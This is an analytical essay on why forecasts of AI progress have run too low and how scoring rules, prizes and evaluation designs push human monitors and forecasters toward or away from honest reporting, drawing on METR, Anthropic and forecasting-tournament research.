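An honest forecaster can underestimate AI progress more than once, as Cotra did. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews forecasts Cotra made that January about METR's time horizon, the length of software task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the trend was getting steeper. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, a pace that would double the horizon every two months.

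That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the error has a simple explanation. Forecasts that extend past trends will be too low whenever the trend steepens, and Cotra had adjusted in the right direction but not by enough.

Forecasters also had honest reasons to distrust the most dramatic evidence. wunan posted a discussion on the forum LessWrong about a system card in which heavy users of AI reported that it multiplied their productivity by a median of two and a mean of more than three. The response was disbelief, because METR had earlier found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up at about twelvefold, and METR treated the figure as very loose evidence. Discounting such self-reports is good practice because they have misled people before, even when they later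 turn out to have been right about the direction.

### What the differences between groups show

Most groups in Todd's scoring made forecasts that were too low, but the order of the groups is more informative. Reputation could explain the results for company leaders, who gain from talking up their technology and were the only group to forecast too high. It fits the groups at the other end badly. Members of the public have no reputation as forecasters to protect, yet they missed by about as much as anyone. Superforecasters built their reputations on accuracy, and forecasters whose audience judges them on accuracy have no reason to shade their forecasts.

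Differences in knowledge explain the same order more simply. Company leaders had seen unreleased models and knew their own spending plans, and AI experts followed the research, which most of the public did not. Leaders can also help their predictions come true by spending more, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to found or join an AI company. Reputation may have contributed to the gaps, but Todd's scores cannot separate its effect from these other causes.

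Reputation has more influence on longer-range forecasts, because few people will remember a forecast for the 2040s when it can be checked. An expert who wants to look well informed is therefore safest repeating what the audience already believes. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

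Superforecasters were therefore slightly less conservative than experts on this question, the reverse of their positions in Todd's scoring. If concern for reputation made superforecasters cautious as a group, we would expect them to give later dates here too. But the condition "assuming that it happens this century" makes the dates hard to compare. Suppose one group is 95% sure that the event will happen by 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens this century, and another is only 60% sure, with a median of 2047. The second group seems more bullish, but it gives the event only a 30% chance by 2047, while the first gives it a 47.5% chance by 2050.

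The panel's dates are about twenty years later than those of some specialists. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their milestone differs slightly from the panel's, and they had seen METR's assessment, which came out months after the panel answered. Neither group has published private estimates alongside its public ones, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from how they presented their views rather than from what they believe.

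### Forecasters moving together

METR's assessment also prompted the most visible cluster of revised forecasts in the record. Five days after it appeared, Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts for AI that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

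Forecasters who move in the same direction within two weeks may be copying each other, or they may have read the same report. Lifland and colleagues name METR's assessment as their biggest single reason for moving. They took it to imply that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

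A forecaster could reasonably make a large revision after such a surprise without imitating anyone. Suppose a forecaster had put a 10% chance on a fast world, where a speed-up of 1.7 by November was 30% likely, and a 90% chance on a slow world, where it was 1% likely. The overall probability of the speed-up would have been 3.9%, and once it happened, the probability of the fast world would rise to 77%. If the forecaster thought there was a 20% chance that METR's report was uninformative, it would still rise to about 64%.

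Herding would produce a more specific pattern. Forecasters who revised later would move closer to those who had revised earlier than METR's evidence justified, especially when their own data supported a different forecast. No one has published a dated set of forecasts that could show this. The reactions Mowshowitz collected are not a substitute, because people who change their minds have more to announce than people who don't, so the collection probably overstates how many revised their forecasts. Even in that collection, the new dates differed by several years, and Mowshowitz gave a section to the many sceptics.

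Two of the most detailed objections to METR's interpretation came from pseudonymous writers, nostalgebraist and dprkay. This is weak evidence that disagreeing under one's own name had become risky, because pseudonyms are common on LessWrong, where both wrote, and a writer with a well-known pseudonym still has a reputation to lose.

Lifland and colleagues wrote that they wanted to publish quickly because the subject was urgent, and that their modelling might contain errors. A group competing to be first would also publish quickly, but it would have less reason to point out possible mistakes or ask for corrections. Whatever the forecasters' motives, their revised forecasts all draw on METR's assessment, so readers who count them as independent confirmations of it will overestimate how much is known.

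### What monitors have said about their own reports

No monitor of AI progress appears to have said publicly that it softened, withheld or inflated an estimate to protect its reputation. No one seems to have systematically compared monitors' private estimates with their published ones either. METR's reading of Anthropic's August report comes closest, but it covers only one company and one sentence. Katja Grace's suspicion that some people keep quiet for fear of being accused of crying wolf therefore remains unconfirmed.

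Experts have little reason to admit shading their warnings to protect their reputations, so the lack of such admissions is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Monitors have mostly pointed to other causes. Cotra blamed reliance on past trends. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". This statement gives the direction of the effect but not its size, as the theory predicts for an expert with a reputation at stake. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size, and METR reported that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

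A disclaimer from July looks more like institutional caution. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's disclosure that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming code quality had not changed, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate appeared under a note that this was Kwa's opinion and that others at METR disagreed. An organization protecting its reputation might well publish an alarming estimate this way, leaving one employee to take the blame if it proved wrong.

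The estimate was less alarming than it sounds. On Cotra's simple model, doubling research labour speeds up software progress by a factor of about 1.4. If software supplies between half and two thirds of overall progress, overall progress speeds up by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3, which is close to what Greenblatt expected for the year. Kwa's figure was a lower bound, so the true effect could have been greater. But the factor of two found by one of METR's researchers did not mean that METR was withholding evidence in July that the pace of overall progress had doubled.

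The terms on which evaluators work offer a more direct way to look for softening. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their October review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments but changed no conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, and a review that a company has blocked never appears in the record.

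For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its review of the February report is easier to check because readers can see how its criticism changed after the company responded. METR published both the original review and a version updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences.

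## How the way monitors are scored changes what they report

Terms of access determine what a company can remove from an evaluator's report, but not what the evaluator chooses to write. That choice depends partly on how the audience will judge the evaluator. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare two ways of judging a forecaster. If a rule fixed in advance penalizes the size of the error, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. If an audience waits for the outcome and then forms an opinion of the forecaster's ability, the forecaster usually has an incentive not to report honestly.

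In the running example, a monitor's evidence points to a doubling where everyone expected no change, so its honest estimate is 1.5. With both standard deviations at 0.5, a penalty equal to the squared error would average 0.125 if the monitor published 1.5, 0.188 if it lowered the number to 1.25, and 0.139 if it exaggerated to 1.62, as it would in a contest for the closest forecast.

Setting the scoring rule in advance is not enough to make monitors report honestly if the rule still measures how able they appear. Meloso and colleagues found that, when the prior favored one outcome more strongly, honesty was no more common with a computer rating reporters' likely ability than with human evaluators.

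### A penalty that makes honesty pay

For yes-or-no questions, the usual penalty is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the published probability, y, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, trace such rules to meteorologists of the 1950s. A monitor that believes the probability is p expects a penalty of

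p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

The monitor cannot change the first term on the right. The second is zero if it publishes p and positive otherwise. A rule with this property is called strictly proper. A monitor with a posterior of 31% expects a penalty of 0.214 if it publishes 31%, 0.240 if it publishes 15%, and 0.298 if it publishes 60%.

Some penalties for error don't encourage honest reports. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the same monitor would expect to lose 0.31 + 0.38y, and would do best to publish zero. Under that rule, monitors would do best to publish zero for any event they thought less likely than not.

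Strictly proper scoring rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 70% and two forecasters say 90% and 51%. The Brier score ranks the 51% forecast higher, but the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, reverses the order. Whoever pays the monitors therefore has to choose a rule before seeing the forecasts.

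The Brier score gives monitors only a weak incentive to report honestly when probabilities are low. A monitor that believes the probability is 17% but publishes the 5% others expect adds only about 0.015 to its average penalty, on a scale where the worst penalty is 1. Even a mild fear of looking foolish could outweigh so small a penalty.

### Ten quiet years

Honest scoring takes a long time to show who is right about a rare event. Suppose that every January one monitor puts the chance of a dangerous jump in AI progress that year at 5%, and another puts it at 20%. If no jump happens for ten years, the chance of that was 60% under the first monitor's forecasts (0.95¹⁰) and 11% under the second's (0.8¹⁰). The record therefore favours the first monitor by about 5.6 to 1.

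| Events in ten years | Odds in favour of the 5% monitor | Total penalty, 5% monitor | Total penalty, 20% monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 to 1 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 1.60 |

If the event happens once, the two monitors' records are nearly equal, and the 5% monitor still has a slightly better score. Readers would probably remember that it had called the event very unlikely, and might trust the other monitor more than the record justifies.

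Over a decade, scoring also penalises understatement less reliably than overstatement. If the true risk is 20% a year, a monitor that says 5% will outscore one that says 20% after ten years in 38% of cases. If the true risk is 5%, the monitor that says 20% will be ahead in only 9% of cases. The odds in favour of the right monitor would typically take about 21 years to reach 20 to 1 in the first case and 32 years in the second.

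Watching ten laboratories for one year would be quicker only if the laboratories accelerated independently of one another. Witkowski and colleagues point out that if all the questions in a forecasting competition are copies of one another, the competition can't reliably identify the best forecaster, however many questions it includes.

### A prize for the best score

Few forecasters are paid for each point they score. The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, named the top 2% superforecasters, and many other competitions reward only the leaders. Such rewards again give forecasters a reason to exaggerate, even when the score is strictly proper.

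Witkowski and colleagues imagine two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80% and 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster considers 20% likely. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80% likely. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* observes that the top performers on a single question are always overconfident.

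Competitors do think this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, said afterwards that he had modelled the other entrants' submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

A prize can also lead a monitor to understate risk. Suppose the monitor that believes the annual risk is 20% knows that its only rival will say 5%, and that a funder will keep whichever has the better score after ten years. If it publishes 20%, it needs at least two events to win, which gives it a 62% chance. If it publishes 6%, it needs only one event, and its chance rises to 89%. The funder would receive estimates of 5% and 6%, even though one of the monitors believed the risk was 20%.

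*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that asking more questions does not necessarily stop forecasters from hedging to win. In its example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities and the rest know nothing and say 50%. The informed forecaster can improve the odds of winning by moving every forecast toward 50%, however many questions there are. Hedging lowers that forecaster's average score but makes it less variable, which helps someone who is already likely to be ahead.

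Suppose there are 32 questions and the informed forecaster is 70% sure of each answer. Honest forecasts of 70% beat the others if at least 20 answers are right, which has a probability of 87%. Forecasts of 60% need only 18 right answers and win 97% of the time. A clear leader among monitors could therefore understate its evidence to protect its ranking, while weaker rivals exaggerated theirs to improve their own. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

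Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their repair is a lottery. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning on a single question is

1/n + (1/n)(own score − average score of the others)

where a score is one minus the Brier penalty. A forecaster's chance of winning now rises and falls with a strictly proper score, so honesty is best whatever the others publish. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time by publishing 80% and 49.4% by publishing 95%.

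The subtraction in the formula is important because dividing by someone else's score would restore the distortion. Suppose a funder divided each monitor's Brier penalty by the penalty for a standard forecast of 10%. In a year without the event, the standard forecast's penalty is 0.01, so dividing by it multiplies the monitor's penalty by 100, compared with about 1.2 in a year with the event. A monitor that believed the event had a 31% chance would then get its best expected score by publishing about 0.6%.

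The lottery often rewards the wrong person. With ten forecasters and one question, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version that holds a lottery on every question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It keeps forecasters honest if they regard the questions as unrelated, and with enough questions it almost always picks the best forecaster.

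If one of two monitors knows the true probabilities, all near 50%, and the other is off by about 22 percentage points each time, the second version needs roughly 1,100 independent questions to pick the better monitor 95% of the time. Comparing total scores would take about 54 questions if both monitors reported honestly. No monitor of AI acceleration has a record of 1,100 independent questions, so a funder that could afford it would do better to pay each monitor according to its own score.

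### Judging one well-timed prediction

A funder must often decide simply whether to support a monitor at all. In *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters*, Deb, Pai and Said (2018) study how to make this choice when the forecaster will say anything to be hired. In their model, the forecaster is either good or bad, and knows which. Before a yes-or-no outcome occurs, the forecaster privately receives a series of clues about it and makes a report after each one. A good forecaster gets more accurate clues. The employer sees the reports and the outcome, then decides whether to hire the forecaster.

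If the employer could see the clues, it would look at their consistency as well as their accuracy, because a good forecaster's clues mostly agree with each other. But any forecaster can fake consistency by repeating the same report, so rewarding consistent reports would encourage forecasters to ignore new evidence.

Deb and colleagues find that the best rule is much simpler, as long as the employer doesn't decide by lottery. The employer chooses one date, hires the forecaster if the prediction on that date proves right, and ignores every other report. The forecaster then does best to name whichever outcome seems more likely on that date, and has no reason to defend an old prediction against new evidence.

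The date should not be too late. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time, a bad forecaster's are right 60% of the time, and the outcome leaves no doubt about the truth.

| Clues received before the prediction | Good forecaster right | Bad forecaster right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 points |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 points |

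With these accuracies, the good forecaster is easiest to tell from the bad one after five clues. After one clue, luck hides much of the difference in skill, and after 21 the bad forecaster has nearly caught up. By the same reasoning, a funder would learn little about skill from asking who recognized acceleration once the evidence was public.

The rule can produce the same result even if the employer doesn't commit to it beforehand, which makes it more practical for a government or charity whose staff may change. But it depends on there being only two possible outcomes, and Deb and colleagues assume for most of the paper that both are equally likely at the start. If the prior probability of acceleration were 5%, good and bad monitors would nearly all predict "no acceleration", so the funder would learn little about them. The rule also rewards only the direction of a prediction, so the public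 would still need the monitor's probability.

### Choosing between an expert and a quack

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* explains how having a judge choose between an expert and a quack can counteract the pressure to report what the audience expects. The expert knows the truth and the quack knows nothing. Both know which of them is the expert, but the judge does not.

For AI, −1 stands for a sharp slowdown, 0 for the usual pace and 1 for a sharp acceleration, and every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. The judge has an estimate that is never more than two thirds away from the truth. Both speakers report a number at the same time, and the judge must pick one of them. If only one report is within two thirds of the judge's estimate, only that report could be true, and the judge picks that speaker. If both could be true, the judge cannot tell them apart.

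The speakers' behavior depends on what the judge does in that case. A quack's invented report of 0 looks plausible 62.5% of the time, and an invented report of 1 only 33% of the time. If the judge chose between plausible reports by tossing a coin, the quack would stay near the middle. The same would happen if the speakers' reward were the judge's opinion of them, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, because two equally credible speakers would have to be rewarded equally.

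The judge can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme report when both are plausible. Suppose a quack whose report is plausible gets chosen 41% of the time after saying 0 and 78% of the time after saying 1. A report of 1 is plausible less often, so either report succeeds about 26% of the time overall, and the quack gains nothing by staying near the middle. In the best outcome for the judge, the quack's reports are spread as widely as the truth, and the expert tells the truth because a false report might clash with the judge's estimate. The judge then picks the expert 74% of the time. Favouring extreme reports does not make the judge less accurate, because the two speakers were equally credible.

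Having a judge choose between the speakers is therefore not enough by itself, because the pull toward the middle returns if the judge tosses a coin. The model also has other equilibria, including one in which neither speaker conveys any information. A real funder might break ties in favor of the less surprising monitor because that choice is easier to defend, which would encourage the caution that the model removes.

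The expert still reports honestly under several changes to the assumptions. The expert need not know the exact truth, as long as the quack's evidence is a degraded version of the expert's. If extreme outcomes are rare enough, the expert still reports them but the quack does not, so a very surprising report can only have come from the expert. If the judge starts out 60% confident in one speaker who is actually a quack, that speaker reports only outcomes in the middle two thirds of the range. A well-regarded monitor that always reports the usual pace may therefore deserve more scrutiny than an unknown one.

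All this applies only if the judge has some independent knowledge and exactly one speaker is better informed. A government with its own technical staff might qualify as such a judge when it compares two evaluators, but most readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic could not.

### Forecasts that come due next quarter

Monitors could build a record faster by forecasting quantities that become known every few months. Suppose an index of AI capabilities gains an average of 3 points a quarter at the old pace and 6 at a doubled one, and chance typically shifts each quarter's gain by 3 points. One quarter's result would typically favour the correct pace by about 1.65 to 1, and four independent quarters by about 7 to 1. The yearly forecasts of a rare event took ten years to reach similar odds.

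Forecasters have done reasonably well on some questions of this kind. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with the year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, where the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. They were also 20 points too low for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

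It is much less clear that accuracy on such questions carries over to forecasts of acceleration. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, support tournaments on intermediate milestones but warn that skill at short, well-defined questions may not transfer to long, vague ones. They also note that benchmarks quickly lose value. Models may have seen the answers in training, or companies may have tuned them to the test, so a forecaster can predict scores well without understanding what the models can do.

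The best available evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 of 172 questions to be resolved. Accuracy on these had almost no correlation with views about humanity's long-term risks, so a reader who trusted only the most accurate short-term forecasters would have found much the same range of opinions as in the whole group. Short-term skill could still be useful for judging those risks, since nobody yet knows which long-term views are right.

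On average, superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. But both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and making cheap green hydrogen. A general habit of cautious forecasting would have led them to underestimate progress in both AI and climate technology, so their errors on AI probably had more specific causes.

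Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Short-term scores are therefore a poor way to find monitors who will notice acceleration. A monitor who always extends the current trend can top the rankings for years, but will be wrong as soon as the trend steepens.

Because the outcomes lie decades away, the tournament also tested how well participants could predict each other's answers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and those who did it worst put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The best predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments better, but anyone with a typical view would also have scored well by assuming, as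 people often do, that others think the same way. Choosing monitors by this test could therefore favour conventional opinions over accurate ones.

Better questions would cover the causes of progress as well as its pace, since an index can also rise faster because a laboratory bought more chips. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI systems the most relevant early indicator, though they add that more automation may only maintain the current pace of progress. Outsiders could score such forecasts only if laboratories published the internal data or let an evaluator check it.

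Scored short-term forecasts can still reveal what a monitor thinks about acceleration. In the index example, a monitor that believes there is a 31% chance of a doubled pace should forecast a gain of 3.9 points next quarter. If it announces a 10% chance instead, a forecast consistent with that would be 3.3. A reader who saw "10%" and "3.9" side by side could ask the monitor to explain the difference. To avoid the question, the monitor would have to lower its scored forecast to 3.3 too, but this would raise its expected squared error by only about 4%.
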